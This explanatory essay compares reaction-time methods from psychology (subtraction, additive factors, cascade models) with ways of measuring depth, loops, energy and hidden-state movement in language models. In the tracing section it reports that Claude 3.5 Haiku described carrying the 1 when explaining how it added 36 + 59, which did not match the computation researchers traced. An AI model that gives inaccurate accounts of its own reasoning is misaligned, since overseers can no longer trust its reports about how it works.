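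This answers much of the objection, but not all of it. A translator can only stretch, rotate and shift the hidden state, so it will miss an answer that takes a more complicated calculation to decode. It may also detect an answer in a layer before the rest of the network has used it. Settling depth therefore always depends on the lens. If the logit lens detects an answer at layer 30 and the tuned lens detects it at layer 18, it is safer to conclude that the answer was available by layer 18 than that the model took until layer 30 to compute it.

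### Late changes and continued work

A change in the late layers may also affect only how the answer is written, such as "56", "fifty-six" or "\$56". Jensen–Shannon divergence compares probabilities across the whole vocabulary, so it treats this like a change from 54 to 56. Hu and colleagues largely avoid the problem by comparing only two candidate answers, but this misses any third candidate. For settling depth, one could add up the probabilities of all the tokens that mean the same thing, or use questions with a fixed answer format.

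*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) gives direct evidence that late layers mostly make fine adjustments. The researchers ran math word problems through Llama 3.1 70B, then ran them again with one layer skipped, and measured how much this changed what the later layers did. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had little effect on the layers after it, yet the second-half layers were as important for the prediction as the earlier ones. Predictions read from intermediate layers with the logit lens also started to approach the final prediction at about the middle of the network. The researchers conclude that the first half gathers and combines information, and the second half refines the probabilities.

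They then tested whether harder problems use deeper layers. For each problem they calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by how much each layer affected later tokens. The score did not rise with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. They used only 20 examples at each level, and the score measures influence on later tokens rather than when the current prediction settles. So the result doesn't contradict the findings about deep-thinking tokens, but it is a reason to doubt that a late-settling token involves a longer chain of reasoning.

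The depth at which a model appears to finish processing can vary greatly with the measure used. *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (2026) compared the logit lens with a measure of when layers stop overwriting the hidden state and start reinforcing what is already there. In MiniMax-M2, that change came between 26 and 47 percent of the way through the network, depending on the task, while the logit lens prediction came close to the final one only at 89 to 94 percent.

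Computation can also continue after the prediction has settled. The lens decodes only the next token, but the same pass can compute information used for much later tokens. When a model writes a comma, the lens may show the comma at an early layer while later layers are still collecting information about the sentence. However, in the layer-skipping experiment, skipping most layers in the second half had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. Work for later text therefore seems to happen mainly in the first half, where a prediction that settles early would be easiest to mistake for a lack of activity.

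### Early exit and looped layers

In models that can stop early or loop through the same layers, greater depth takes more running time. These models stop when confidence in a prediction is high enough, when the prediction stops changing, or when a small trained component called an exit gate signals them to stop. They can't use settling depth as the stopping rule, because it compares each layer with a final prediction that does not yet exist.

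*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) describes a looped model that stops when two successive predictions are nearly identical. The researchers had not trained it to stop early, but doing so only lowered its score on a conversation benchmark from 5.63 to 5.56. The model took 3.5 more loops on average for questions about moral scenarios than for high school mathematics. Most people would expect the opposite if loops measured the amount of reasoning. A prediction may also keep changing because several continuations are about equally good.

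The count also depends on the previous token. The model needed one or two fewer loops when it started each token from the final state of the previous one instead of from a random state. This is another failure of pure insertion, because the number of loops for a token then partly reflects work done on the one before. For some tokens, such as the number 3 in a word problem about an omelette, the hidden state never settled but cycled through a repeating pattern. A rule that ends the loops only when the hidden state itself stops changing could run to the limit on such a token, even if the prediction were simple.

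Other models learn when to stop. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained two models, called Ouro, that can run their layers up to four times. After each loop, a learned gate gives a probability of stopping, and the model stops once the cumulative probability passes a threshold. If the gate gives 0.2 after the first loop and 0.5 after the second, the cumulative probability is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so with a threshold of 0.5 the model stops after two loops.

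More loops improve accuracy only up to a point. On a broad test of knowledge, the smaller Ouro model got 41 percent right with one loop, 60 with two and 67 with three or four. With eight loops, twice the number used in training, its accuracy fell to 64 percent. The reasoning version of the larger model scored 70 percent on the 2024 AIME with three loops and 39 percent with eight.

The gate's training also affects what a loop count means. In the final stage, Zhu and colleagues trained it to continue if another loop would improve the prediction by more than a small amount. The gate should therefore stop early both when the prediction is already right and when more loops wouldn't fix it. This makes the loop count closer to an estimate of how much extra computation would help than to a measure of difficulty. Human response times have the same problem when people give up quickly on hard puzzles.

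### Whether loops track difficulty

The clearest positive result comes from a task whose difficulty the researchers controlled. In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) trained small models on arithmetic expressions with up to ten operations. The models' predictions stayed uncertain for more loops when expressions had more operations, even though the input didn't include the expression's length. In a second task, the models had to determine whether a string of bits contained an odd or even number of ones, and predictions again stayed uncertain for more loops when the strings were longer. These findings fit those of Moosa and colleagues for their artificial language.

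But the number of loops depended on training as much as on the problem. With one training method and a simple rule that stopped the looping when the model was confident, the model needed 1.4 loops on average to reach 95 percent accuracy. Models trained together with a learned gate needed 2.8 or 3.6 loops for the same accuracy, depending on the type of gate. The expressions were equally hard in all three cases, so a loop count, like a token count, should be compared with a baseline from the same model.

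Training labels can introduce a similar ambiguity. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), one existing method for deciding how many loops each token should get produces a proxy for difficulty rather than the first loop at which the model predicts the token correctly. The paper proposes checking every loop during training and choosing the depth from the model's own correct predictions.

A late or unstable prediction can also be a sign of a wrong answer. *LoopCD* (2026) reports that a looped model's incorrect answers to both mathematics and programming problems contained a higher proportion of "hard" tokens, whose predictions tend to be unstable from loop to loop. By contrast, Chen and colleagues found that correct answers usually had more late-settling tokens. The two groups defined their tokens differently and used different kinds of model, so both results may be right. Together they rule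 out a general rule that more revision inside the network means better reasoning.

### From loops to milliseconds

Popescu and colleagues also reported how long their models took on a single consumer graphics processor. The table compares runs that used every available loop with runs that could stop early.

| Model and task | Average loops | Time per example |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B, OpenBookQA | 4.00 | 99.1 ms |
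| The same with a learned gate | 2.80 | 69.3 ms |
| Ouro-1.4B, ARC-Challenge | 4.00 | 616.2 ms |
| The same with a learned gate | 2.65 | 408.8 ms |
| Small arithmetic model | 6.00 | 0.066 ms |
| The same with a confidence rule | 1.26 | 0.049 ms |

For Ouro on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the times come to about 24.8 ms per loop in both rows. The times are so closely proportional to the loop counts that the early-exit times may have been calculated from those counts, and the paper calls them estimates in places. The arithmetic model's results are more realistic. It ran 79 percent fewer loops but took only 26 percent less time, because much of the time was spent on other things, including checking whether to stop. With one stopping rule, it ran slightly fewer loops than the maximum but took longer than it would have without checking.

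If loops take a constant time, Donders's subtraction can work for a looped model in a way it can't for a standard one. When two prompts differ by one loop per token, their processing times should differ by a predictable number of milliseconds, but only if the prompts are equally long. With the learned gate, Ouro used slightly fewer loops on ARC-Challenge, another set of science questions, than on OpenBookQA, yet took almost six times as long. This was probably because each ARC-Challenge prompt contained 25 worked examples, while the OpenBookQA prompts contained none.

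## Additive effects and the overlapping processes that imitate separate stages

Like response time, settling depth and loop count are totals. A total of 31 layers does not show whether the work was done in separate steps. Donders tried to divide response time by adding a step to the task. His method requires pure insertion, the assumption that adding a step leaves the others unchanged. Sternberg found a way to look for separate steps without adding one to the task.

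### Two factors and four conditions

His additive-factor method, which he set out in *The discovery of processing stages* (1969), keeps the task fixed and varies two factors, each of which should slow a different process. Blurring a picture should slow perception, for example, and offering more possible responses should slow the choice between them. If each factor has an easy and a hard level, there are four conditions. T00 is the mean time when both factors are easy, T10 and T01 are the mean times when only one of them is hard, and T11 is the mean time when both are hard. The interaction contrast is

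T11 − T10 − T01 + T00

Two factors have additive effects on response time when the hard level of one adds the same amount of time at every level of the other. The interaction between them is then zero.

Suppose a task takes 10 units of time, which could be milliseconds or layers, when both factors are easy. Making the first factor hard lengthens the process it affects by 3 units, and making the second hard lengthens its process by 5.

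| Arrangement | T00 | T10 | T01 | T11 | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successive stages | 10 | 13 | 15 | 18 | 0 |
| Two parallel processes, each 10 units long, that must both finish | 10 | 13 | 15 | 15 | −3 |

When two processes run in parallel, the response has to wait for the slower one. If one takes 15 units of time, lengthening the other from 10 to 13 doesn't change the response time.

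Sternberg inferred that factors with additive effects influence different stages, and that factors that interact share at least one stage. For mean times, this inference doesn't require the stages' durations to be independent of each other. It does require the factors to slow the processes without replacing them or adding new ones, so Külpe's objection to subtraction still applies if a harder condition makes people do the task differently. The method also can't measure how long each stage takes, which is what Donders most wanted to know. An interaction contrast of zero is equally compatible with stages of 4 and 6 units and with stages of 9 and 1, and it doesn't show which stage comes first.

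In a 1982 experiment that Sternberg describes, Andries Sanders and colleagues used the method to find out which mental processes suffer after a night without sleep. Sixteen people saw the digits 2 to 5 as patterns of dots, some of them degraded by extra dots, and responded aloud. Under the easy rule they named the digit. Under the hard rule they said "three" for 2, "four" for 3, "five" for 4 and "two" for 5. They did this after a normal night and after a night awake in the laboratory.

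Lack of sleep slowed responses by 17 ms when the digits were intact and by 98 ms when they were degraded, a contrast of 81 ms. But it slowed them by almost the same amount under the easy rule as under the hard one. The means differed from perfect additivity by only 1.0 ms on average, which corresponds to a contrast of about 4 ms if Sternberg fitted each group of four means separately. The effects of stimulus quality and the response rule were also close to additive. Sternberg concludes that lack of sleep impaired digit identification but not response selection.

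The evidence is weaker than these small deviations suggest. The original data no longer exist, so Sternberg could only estimate their precision indirectly. People also failed to respond on about 11 percent of trials, so those response times are missing.

In another example, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene had people judge whether a number was above or below five. According to *Timing the Brain*, he varied whether the number appeared as a digit or a word, how far it was from five, and which hand gave the response. The effects on response time were additive, as expected if reading the number, comparing it with five and responding were separate stages.

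### Processes that run alongside each other

Additive effects are therefore easy to explain with successive stages, but the method is only as good as the alternatives it can exclude. Richard Schweickert (1978), in *A Critical Path Generalization of the Additive Factor Method*, applied a technique that engineers use to schedule projects. Some processes must wait for others, while the rest can run at the same time. The total time is the length of the longest chain of processes, called the critical path. A process outside that chain has some slack, meaning that it can take longer without delaying the response. If a factor lengthens one process, then

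new total = old total + (added duration − slack)

when the added duration exceeds the slack. Otherwise the total stays the same.

Suppose two processes run in parallel, one taking 10 units of time and the other 4. The shorter process has a slack of 6, so a factor that lengthens it by 5 does not change the total time. An experimenter could easily conclude that the factor had no effect on the process, or that the process did not exist.

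Slack can also make separate processes appear to interact. Suppose X and Y run one after the other, taking 4 units each, while a third process runs in parallel and takes 10. The response time is then 10 units. Lengthening X by 3 raises it to 11, lengthening Y by 5 raises it to 13, and doing both raises it to 16. The contrast is 16 − 11 − 13 + 10 = 2, even though each factor affects only its own process. Schweickert therefore warned against taking an interaction as a sign that two factors affect the same process.

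He and the psychologist James Townsend later extended these results to processes whose durations depend on each other. Townsend's review *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* (1990) gives general rules for the sign of the contrast. The contrast is negative for independent parallel processes that must all finish before the next stage starts, as in the table above, and positive if the next stage can start once the first of them finishes. Both rules assume that each factor affects a different parallel process, and Townsend adds that the contrast can be interpreted only if both factors have a clear effect.

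That last requirement rules out using the response time of a standard language model. If a model answers with a single token, its forward pass takes equally long in all four conditions. The contrast is then zero because neither factor affects the time, so it is not evidence for stages.

A stage can also contain several processes that run in parallel. Suppose processes A and B start at the same time and C starts when both have finished. A factor that lengthens C adds the same amount to the response time however long A and B take. Schweickert, Fisher and Goldstein (2010), in *Additive factors and stages of mental processes in task networks*, define a stage for such arrangements and show that factors acting on processes in different stages have additive effects. Factors acting on different processes in the same stage may interact, but don't have to.

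### How a parallel system can produce serial times

Researchers have often tried to detect successive steps more simply, by giving people more items to process and plotting the response time. In 1966 Sternberg found that the time people took to search a short list in memory rose in a straight line with the number of items. He took this as evidence that they checked one item after another.

Townsend showed that some parallel systems produce the same line. Suppose the time to process one item is exponentially distributed with a mean of 40 ms. The table gives the average time to finish all the items in three systems.

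| Items | One after another | All at once, each at full speed | All at once, sharing a fixed capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 ms | 40 ms | 40 ms |
| 2 | 80 ms | 60 ms | 80 ms |
| 3 | 120 ms | 73 ms | 120 ms |
| 4 | 160 ms | 83 ms | 160 ms |

When every item runs at full speed, the total time still rises with the number of items, because the slowest of four tends to take longer than the slowest of two. But each added item raises it by less, so Sternberg could exclude this kind of system because his line was straight. When the items share a fixed capacity, four items each run at a quarter of the speed. As soon as one finishes, the other three divide its share among them, so an item finishes every 40 ms on average. In this example the distribution of total times is the same as in the serial system, so more measurements of the total could not distinguish the two.

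A rising line is therefore evidence of limited capacity, whatever the arrangement. A flat line can be more informative, since a serial system would normally take longer with more items. According to Townsend, researchers kept inferring serial processing from straight lines for years after this problem was known. Two decades after his review, Townsend, Yang and Burns still called the two kinds of system "shockingly hard to tell apart" in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models* (2011). Besides the arrangement, they recommend considering when the system stops, whether its processes depend on each other, and how much capacity it has.

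The same ambiguity affects the looped models that needed more loops to settle when arithmetic expressions were longer. These models may have handled the operations one after another, or worked on all of them in every loop and needed more loops because there was more to do.

### Cascades and alternate pathways

A stage has to finish before the next one starts. In 1979 James McClelland described the cascade model, which removes this restriction. *Reading Aloud* compares it to water running down a flight of stairs. Each process begins using activation from the one before it as soon as any is available, and keeps adjusting as that input changes, so all the processes are soon active together. McClelland nevertheless found that factors affecting the speed of two different processes should have additive effects on response time, while factors affecting the speed of the same process should tend to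 interact.

Overlapping processes can closely imitate separate stages. Suppose two processes form a cascade, each moving gradually towards its input, and the response occurs when the second reaches 60 percent of its final level. The pace of each process depends on its time constant, the time it would take to cover about 63 percent of the distance to a fixed input. Let the time constants be 4 and 6 units, and let one factor add 3 to the first and the other add 5 to the second. The response times are then 10.0, 13.1, 14.7 and 18.1, with a contrast of 0.3. These are almost the same numbers as for successive stages, even though both processes ran from the start, because each process delays the signal by roughly its own time constant and the delays add up.

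*Overlapping stage models and reaction time additivity* (Sternberg, Miller, van der Ham and Sanders, 1995) found approximately additive effects on mean reaction times in a range of other models whose processes overlap, though a different family of such models usually did not produce them.

In the alternate-pathways model, each response uses only one of two routes, yet the mean times can match those of successive stages. Suppose a person takes each route half the time, and both take 10 units. One factor adds 6 units to one route, and the other factor adds 10 units to the other. The mean time is then 10 units with neither factor, 13 with the first, 15 with the second and 18 with both. The increases of 3 and 5 add up to 8, exactly as they would if every response went through two successive stages.

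The variance of the response times distinguishes this model from one with separate stages. If stages are successive and their durations are independent, their variances should add up as well as their means. In the example, the variance is 0 when both factors are easy, 9 and 25 when one is hard, and only 4 when both are hard, where additivity would require 34. Seth Roberts and Sternberg used variances and whole distributions to compare stages with cascades and alternate pathways on five sets of human data. Their tests rejected the competing models but not the stage model with independent durations. Psychologists can therefore sometimes distinguish separate stages from processes that imitate them, but they need more than the four mean response times to do so.

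### The dispute over the Stroop task

In the Stroop task, people name the color of a printed word and are slower when the word names a different color. Tom Stafford and colleagues found that paler colors also slowed people down and the two effects were additive. On Sternberg's account, this suggests that paleness prolongs one stage, in which people distinguish the color, and a conflicting word prolongs a later stage, in which they retrieve and say its name.

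In *Additive Factors Do Not Imply Discrete Processing Stages*, Stafford and Gurney (2011) simulated the task with an existing neural network model and a standard model of decision making. They reported that single-stage models accounted for the additive effects, and concluded that such effects do not justify inferring either separate stages or separate places where the factors act.

Sternberg (2013), in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects*, replied that he had never claimed such a strict implication. Additive effects support the combined hypothesis that there are successive stages and that each factor influences only one of them, just as any successful prediction supports a theory. If other theories make the same prediction, researchers have to look for further predictions on which the theories differ.

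Sternberg also disputed the simulation, in which Stafford and Gurney had used five levels of color saturation. From the palest color to the strongest, the extra time for a conflicting word compared with a neutral one was 1.77, 1.10, 1.00, 1.12 and 1.47, in arbitrary units. If the effects had been additive, all five numbers would have been equal. Sternberg also found the model implausible because, in the model, a pale color slowed recognition of the word as well as the color. Recognizing a word probably depends on its brightness against the background, which was the same at every saturation level.

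The numbers support Sternberg on the simulation, but a smaller experiment could easily have missed the interaction. Testing only the second and fourth levels would have given 1.10 and 1.12, a contrast of 0.02. Using more than two levels of each factor, as Sternberg recommends elsewhere, protects against this.

The two sides disagree less about the logic than the titles of their papers suggest, since both accept that additive effects don't prove that stages exist. They still disagree about what additive effects do show. Sternberg argues that in every alternative model that has worked so far, including the cascade, the additive effects come from distinct processes that the factors influence separately. If he is right, additive effects are still good evidence for two processes, but weaker evidence that one finishes before the other begins.

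### Why depth effects may add up in a language model

Processes in a language model are likely to overlap. Because all the layers add to the same running sum, layer 16 can already use a partial result from layer 15, much as in a cascade. The layers themselves run one after another, but if identifying a state takes layers 5 to 25 and finding its capital takes layers 15 to 35, the two processes overlap for ten layers.

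Treating each layer as a stage would therefore be a mistake. Sternberg notes that readers of diagrams of the mind often make the same mistake, confusing a process, which occupies a period of time, with a processor, which is a piece of machinery. A processor can take part in several stages, and a stage can use more than one processor.

Experiments on the layers fit this picture. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) reports that models kept 72 to 95 percent of their prediction accuracy when researchers deleted a layer or swapped neighboring ones. Swapping layers should have done far more damage if each layer needed the finished output of the one before. The same paper proposes that models work in four broad stages, from combining tokens into words and phrases to sharpening the final prediction. The boundaries between these stages would be gradual, and the robustness of the layers is not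 evidence that one stage ends before the next begins.

The amount of work done by each layer also varies between models. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to translate the hidden states of a shallow model into those of a deeper one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers. An effect of 3 layers in a 36-layer model may therefore correspond to 6 or 7 layers in an 80-layer model, so comparisons between models should use fractions of total depth.

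A single process can also produce additive effects through the shared sum. Suppose every layer adds one unit of evidence for the right answer, and the prediction settles when the evidence reaches 10. One misleading word in the prompt sets the evidence back by 3 units and another sets it back by 5. The prediction then settles at layer 10 with neither word, 13 with the first, 15 with the second and 18 with both. The contrast is zero, even though the same steady accumulation occurs in all four conditions. This is a more serious problem for the method than a cascade, because even Sternberg's weaker conclusion, that there are two distinct processes, would be wrong. Real layers don't all contribute equally, so exact additivity would be a coincidence, but approximate additivity would not be surprising.

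Additive effects on settling depth would therefore not show that a language model works in successive stages. If a factor had no effect on settling depth, the process it acts on could still be present, with enough slack to absorb the change.

### Traced recall and addition

Researchers can test this prediction on computations whose internal arrangement they have traced by other means. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced which internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku contributed to particular outputs. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for an intermediate step that the model didn't write down.

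Recall of this kind seems a good candidate for two successive stages. Biran and colleagues, in *Hopping Too Late* (2024), likewise found that models identify the intermediate item in early layers and the final answer in later ones. When a model got such a question wrong, copying a hidden state from a later layer back to an earlier one often led to the right answer, as one would expect if the second step had started too late, with too few suitable layers left.

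But Lindsey and colleagues also found a connection from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. Suppose the two-step route settles at layers 10, 13, 15 and 18 in the four conditions, and the shortcut always delivers the answer by layer 14. The observed depths are then 10, 13, 14 and 14, and the contrast is −3. The two parallel processes in the first table gave the same contrast, but here the factors act on successive steps. Someone who had only the contrast might wrongly conclude that the model identifies the state and the capital at the same time.

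By contrast, the model used two parallel paths to compute 36 + 59. One estimated the sum, while the other worked out that its last digit was 5. The model then combined the two results to get 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the 1, which didn't match the computation they had traced.

If both paths have to finish, factors that delay them separately should give a negative contrast, provided the paths take about equally long. If the last digit is ready by layer 10 and the rough size by layer 16, delaying the last digit by five layers doesn't delay the answer. The contrast would be zero and the factor would appear to have no effect, even though the path is necessary for the right answer.

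In both cases, tracing provides information that a contrast cannot, because the researchers changed an internal step and observed the effect on the answer. But Lindsey and colleagues traced a simplified replacement for parts of the model, and they estimate that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The depths in these examples are invented, and the traces do not show what the contrasts would be.

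### A factorial test of two-step recall

No one seems to have published an additive-factor experiment on the layers of a large language model. The closest precedent is in research on reading, where psychologists have tested whether small neural networks reproduce additive effects found in people. Besner, Wartak and Robidoux (2008) recall an earlier attempt in which a network failed to produce additive effects of word frequency and visual quality, which led the earlier researchers to suggest that discrete stages might be necessary. In this research, though, the networks served as theories of human reading.

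Two-step recall would suit such an experiment. The prompt could always be "The capital of the state containing ___ is". One factor would be how well known the city is, and the other how well known the state's capital is:

| | Well-known capital (Austin) | Less known capital (Frankfort) |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known city | Dallas | Lexington |
| Less known city | Lubbock | Paducah |

Dallas and Lubbock are both in Texas, so they share the second step, as do the two cities in Kentucky. The researchers would first use one-step prompts, such as "Paducah is in the state of", to check that each factor slows the step it is meant to slow. *A Theoretical Study of Process Dependence for Standard Two-Process Serial Models* (2017) notes that in factorial tests of this kind, the harder level has to shift the whole distribution towards longer times, not just the average. This condition is called stochastic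 dominance. *A Theoretical Study of Process Dependence for Critical Statistics* (2018) gives color as an example of a factor that clearly fails it, since people may process red neither faster nor slower than green.

A model's fixed number of layers limits how late a prompt can settle, a problem that human response times do not have. Suppose a model has 36 layers, the easiest prompts settle at layer 25, and the two factors add 6 and 8 layers. The hardest prompts should settle at layer 39, but they can settle no later than layer 36. The contrast would then be 36 − 31 − 33 + 25 = −3 instead of 0, and two successive stages would look parallel. The experiment should therefore use prompts that the model answers correctly and settles well below the top layer in all four conditions.

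It would also take many prompts. If settling depth has a standard deviation of 8 layers from one prompt to the next, 250 prompts per condition give the contrast a standard error of about one layer, which is enough to distinguish −3 from 0. To claim that the effects are additive, the researchers would have to show that the contrast is close to zero, since failing to find a difference is not sufficient evidence. Showing that it is within one layer of zero would take about 1,000 prompts per condition, or fewer if they compared cities within the same state. Adding a third level of familiarity would help reveal a dip like the one in Stafford and Gurney's simulation.

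Finally, the researchers could follow the two steps separately. At each layer they could read how strongly the model favors Texas and Austin, and replace the representation of Texas with that of California to see whether the answer still changes. If the model works in successive stages, evidence for Austin should begin to rise only after Texas has settled, and replacing Texas after that point should soon stop affecting the answer. In a cascade, evidence for Austin would begin to rise while Texas was still uncertain, and replacing Texas would continue to have some effect for many layers. Either pattern could occur with exactly the same contrast.

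## Activation patterns and energy use as measures of effort

Settling depth measures when a prediction forms. Researchers have also tried to measure how hard a model works while forming it, as brain scans do for people. Effort can mean the number of arithmetic operations, the electrical energy the hardware draws, or how much the model's internal state changes.

A standard model does the same amount of arithmetic for prompts of equal length, but its energy use and how much its internal values change can still depend on the prompt. For example, 3 × 0 and 3 × 7 each take one multiplication, but adding the result to a running total changes the total by 0 in the first case and 21 in the second. The energy used may also differ, because a chip stores numbers as bits and uses energy when a bit switches between 0 and 1.

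### Power that depends on the data

*Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs* (Gregersen, Patel and Choukse, 2024) reports measurements of this effect on graphics processors, the chips that run most language models. The researchers multiplied pairs of 2,048 × 2,048 matrices thousands of times, changing only the numbers in them. The running time stayed the same to within about a microsecond, but the power changed by up to 38 percent. Matrices with sorted values, many zeros or few distinct values drew less power. The researchers suspect that these matrices make fewer bits switch, although their data fit this explanation only loosely. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022) had reported power differences of up to 67 percent on the same type of processor.

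A prompt probably has a smaller effect than the patterns Gregersen and colleagues tested. They usually gave both matrices the same pattern, whereas in a language model one of the two holds the weights, which are the same for every prompt. Processing larger numbers also doesn't necessarily take more power, since power hardly changed when the researchers spread random values more widely around zero. A large change in a model's internal state may therefore use no more electricity than a small one.

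### What an energy meter could detect

Models of energy use generally have no term for difficulty. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) estimates 0.37 joules per output token for a model with 120 billion parameters, using a formula in which the arithmetic per token depends only on the parameter count. *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* (2026) attributes energy per token to the number of bytes the processor handles and the time it takes. Requests in the same batch share the energy used to read the weights, but each needs its own stored context, so the energy per token depends on both other customers' traffic and the length of the text.

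An energy meter can still detect additional tokens. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) capped reasoning at 64, 256 or 1,024 tokens and read the processor's energy counter for each request. A model could stop before the cap, so the energy reflected the number of tokens it generated. Comparisons between models are less reliable. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that token counts put 18 to 24 percent of model pairs in the wrong order of energy use.

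Suppose a processor draws 300 watts and generates a token every 20 ms for a single user. Each token uses 6 joules, and a 500-token response uses 3,000. A reasoning step of 20 written tokens adds 120 joules, or 4 percent. Gregersen and colleagues saw power draw change by up to 10 watts when their job moved to another machine. Over a ten-second response, that is a difference of up to 100 joules, nearly as much as the reasoning step adds. *Direct GPU Energy Measurements of Batch-Level Sharing in Mixture-of-Experts and Recurrent Models* (2026) reports that even idle power varied between sessions. An observer would therefore have to compare runs on the same machine at about the same time. The same step would also add 400 ms to the response time, which an observer could measure without access to the hardware.

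A step inside a forward pass is much harder to detect. If it changed the data in 5 of 80 layers, it could affect the power for only 1.25 ms. Even a 10 percent change in power over that time would be only about 0.04 joules. Gregersen and colleagues read the power every 100 ms, and *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (2026) reports using about the same interval. A 100 ms reading would cover five tokens and 30 joules, so the step would change it by about 0.1 percent.

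Faster sensors solve only part of the problem. *FinGraV* (2024) describes power readings averaged over 1 ms, the time four layers take in this example. It reports a measurement error of 20 percent for a matrix multiplication longer than this window and 80 percent for one much shorter. Someone who owned the hardware could average out random noise by repeating a prompt thousands of times. But different prompts put different numbers through the processor, so their power use could differ even if neither required an extra step.

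### Counting active experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. Most such models use a fixed number of experts per token, so the amount of arithmetic per token is still constant. Some let the number vary, which makes the amount of arithmetic a possible measure of effort.

*LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with 560 billion parameters that uses between 18.6 and 31.3 billion of them for each token. Some of its experts return their input unchanged, which takes no computation, and the router can choose these when a token needs less work. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) applies the design to a smaller model, which uses 2.9 to 4.5 billion parameters per token.

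The number of active experts does not seem to measure reasoning. LongCat-Flash activated more experts on English text than on Chinese or mathematical text. In its first layer, numbers, punctuation and words such as "the" consistently received less computation. *ProbMoE* (2026), which varies the number of experts by another method, found that rarer tokens activated more experts and that tokens that activated few were often numerals. A line of arithmetic might therefore activate fewer experts than a sentence about an unusual plant, even if the arithmetic required more reasoning.

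The number of working experts also varies widely between tokens. In LongCat-Flash, it averaged about eight, with a standard deviation of three. If tokens varied independently, detecting an average increase of half an expert would take about 290 tokens in each condition, far more than one short reasoning step contains. The count is exact, so a researcher with access to the router could need fewer tokens by comparing the same token in the same position across conditions.

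An outside observer has to infer how much arithmetic a model does from time or energy, but equal amounts of arithmetic can take different times. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) compared two ways of distributing the same number of tokens among 16 experts, with the same load on the busiest expert. The processor was slower when three experts handled about 95 percent of the work than when one had the heaviest load and the other 15 shared the rest equally.

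### Movement between tokens and layers

With access to the hidden states, researchers can measure changes inside the model directly. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, calculated two distances at every token t and layer ℓ:

time change = ‖h(t, ℓ) − h(t − 1, ℓ)‖

layer change = ‖h(t, ℓ) − h(t, ℓ − 1)‖

Here h is the hidden state, and the double bars denote the length of a vector. The time change compares neighboring tokens at the same layer, and the layer change compares neighboring layers at the same token. The researchers combined the two changes into a score called StALT. For each token, they averaged the time changes over the layers, giving much more weight to layers with a large layer change, and then averaged the results over the response.

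Suppose a model has two layers, with layer changes of 1 and 3 and time changes of 10 and 6. Applying the softmax function to the layer changes gives weights of about 0.12 and 0.88, so the token's score is 0.12 × 10 + 0.88 × 6, or about 6.5.

In reasoning models, correct answers tended to have higher StALT scores. The table shows how often a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher StALT score, or fewer tokens, than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.50. MATH-500 contains mathematics problems, and GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

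| Model | MATH-500: StALT | MATH-500: fewer tokens | GPQA: StALT | GPQA: fewer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

StALT is thus no better overall than counting tokens. It may still provide information that token counts don't, since it predicted correctness among Qwen3-4B responses of similar length on MATH-500. It separated right from wrong answers better in science and mathematics than in subjects such as history and law.

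The researchers then changed how much reasoning Qwen3-4B had to do. The score was lowest in the base model, higher in the version trained for reasoning with its thinking mode off, and highest with thinking on. The average score fell when the prompt included part of a worked solution. With the full solution, the score still fell among both right and wrong answers, and the overall average returned almost to its original level only because more answers were right.

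In another experiment, the model was trained on solutions to the same problems it would be tested on. Accuracy rose slightly while StALT fell steadily, so StALT does not just measure accuracy. The fall fits the idea that a model relying on memory does less reasoning, and it shows that familiarity with a problem can change the score. Training may also affect the general size of the hidden states, which would make scores from different versions of a model hard to compare.

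### Correcting a path for its length

The hidden states at one layer form a path as the model writes. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, measured how direct this path was:

directness = distance from start to end / total length of the path

Someone who walks 3 km east and then 4 km north has walked 7 km but is only 5 km from the start, so the directness is 5/7, or 0.71. Longer paths usually score lower. In a random walk, directness is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps, falling from about 0.10 after 100 steps to 0.05 after 400. Since models write more on hard problems, their paths on those problems would seem to wander more even if only the length had changed.

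Gjølbye and colleagues compared six reasoning models with similar models without special reasoning training. They used 500 problems each from competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability, a type of logic puzzle. They estimated each problem's difficulty from how often 32 models solved it. For every model and layer, they fitted the usual relation between directness and the logarithm of response length, subtracted the fitted value, and correlated the remainder with difficulty.

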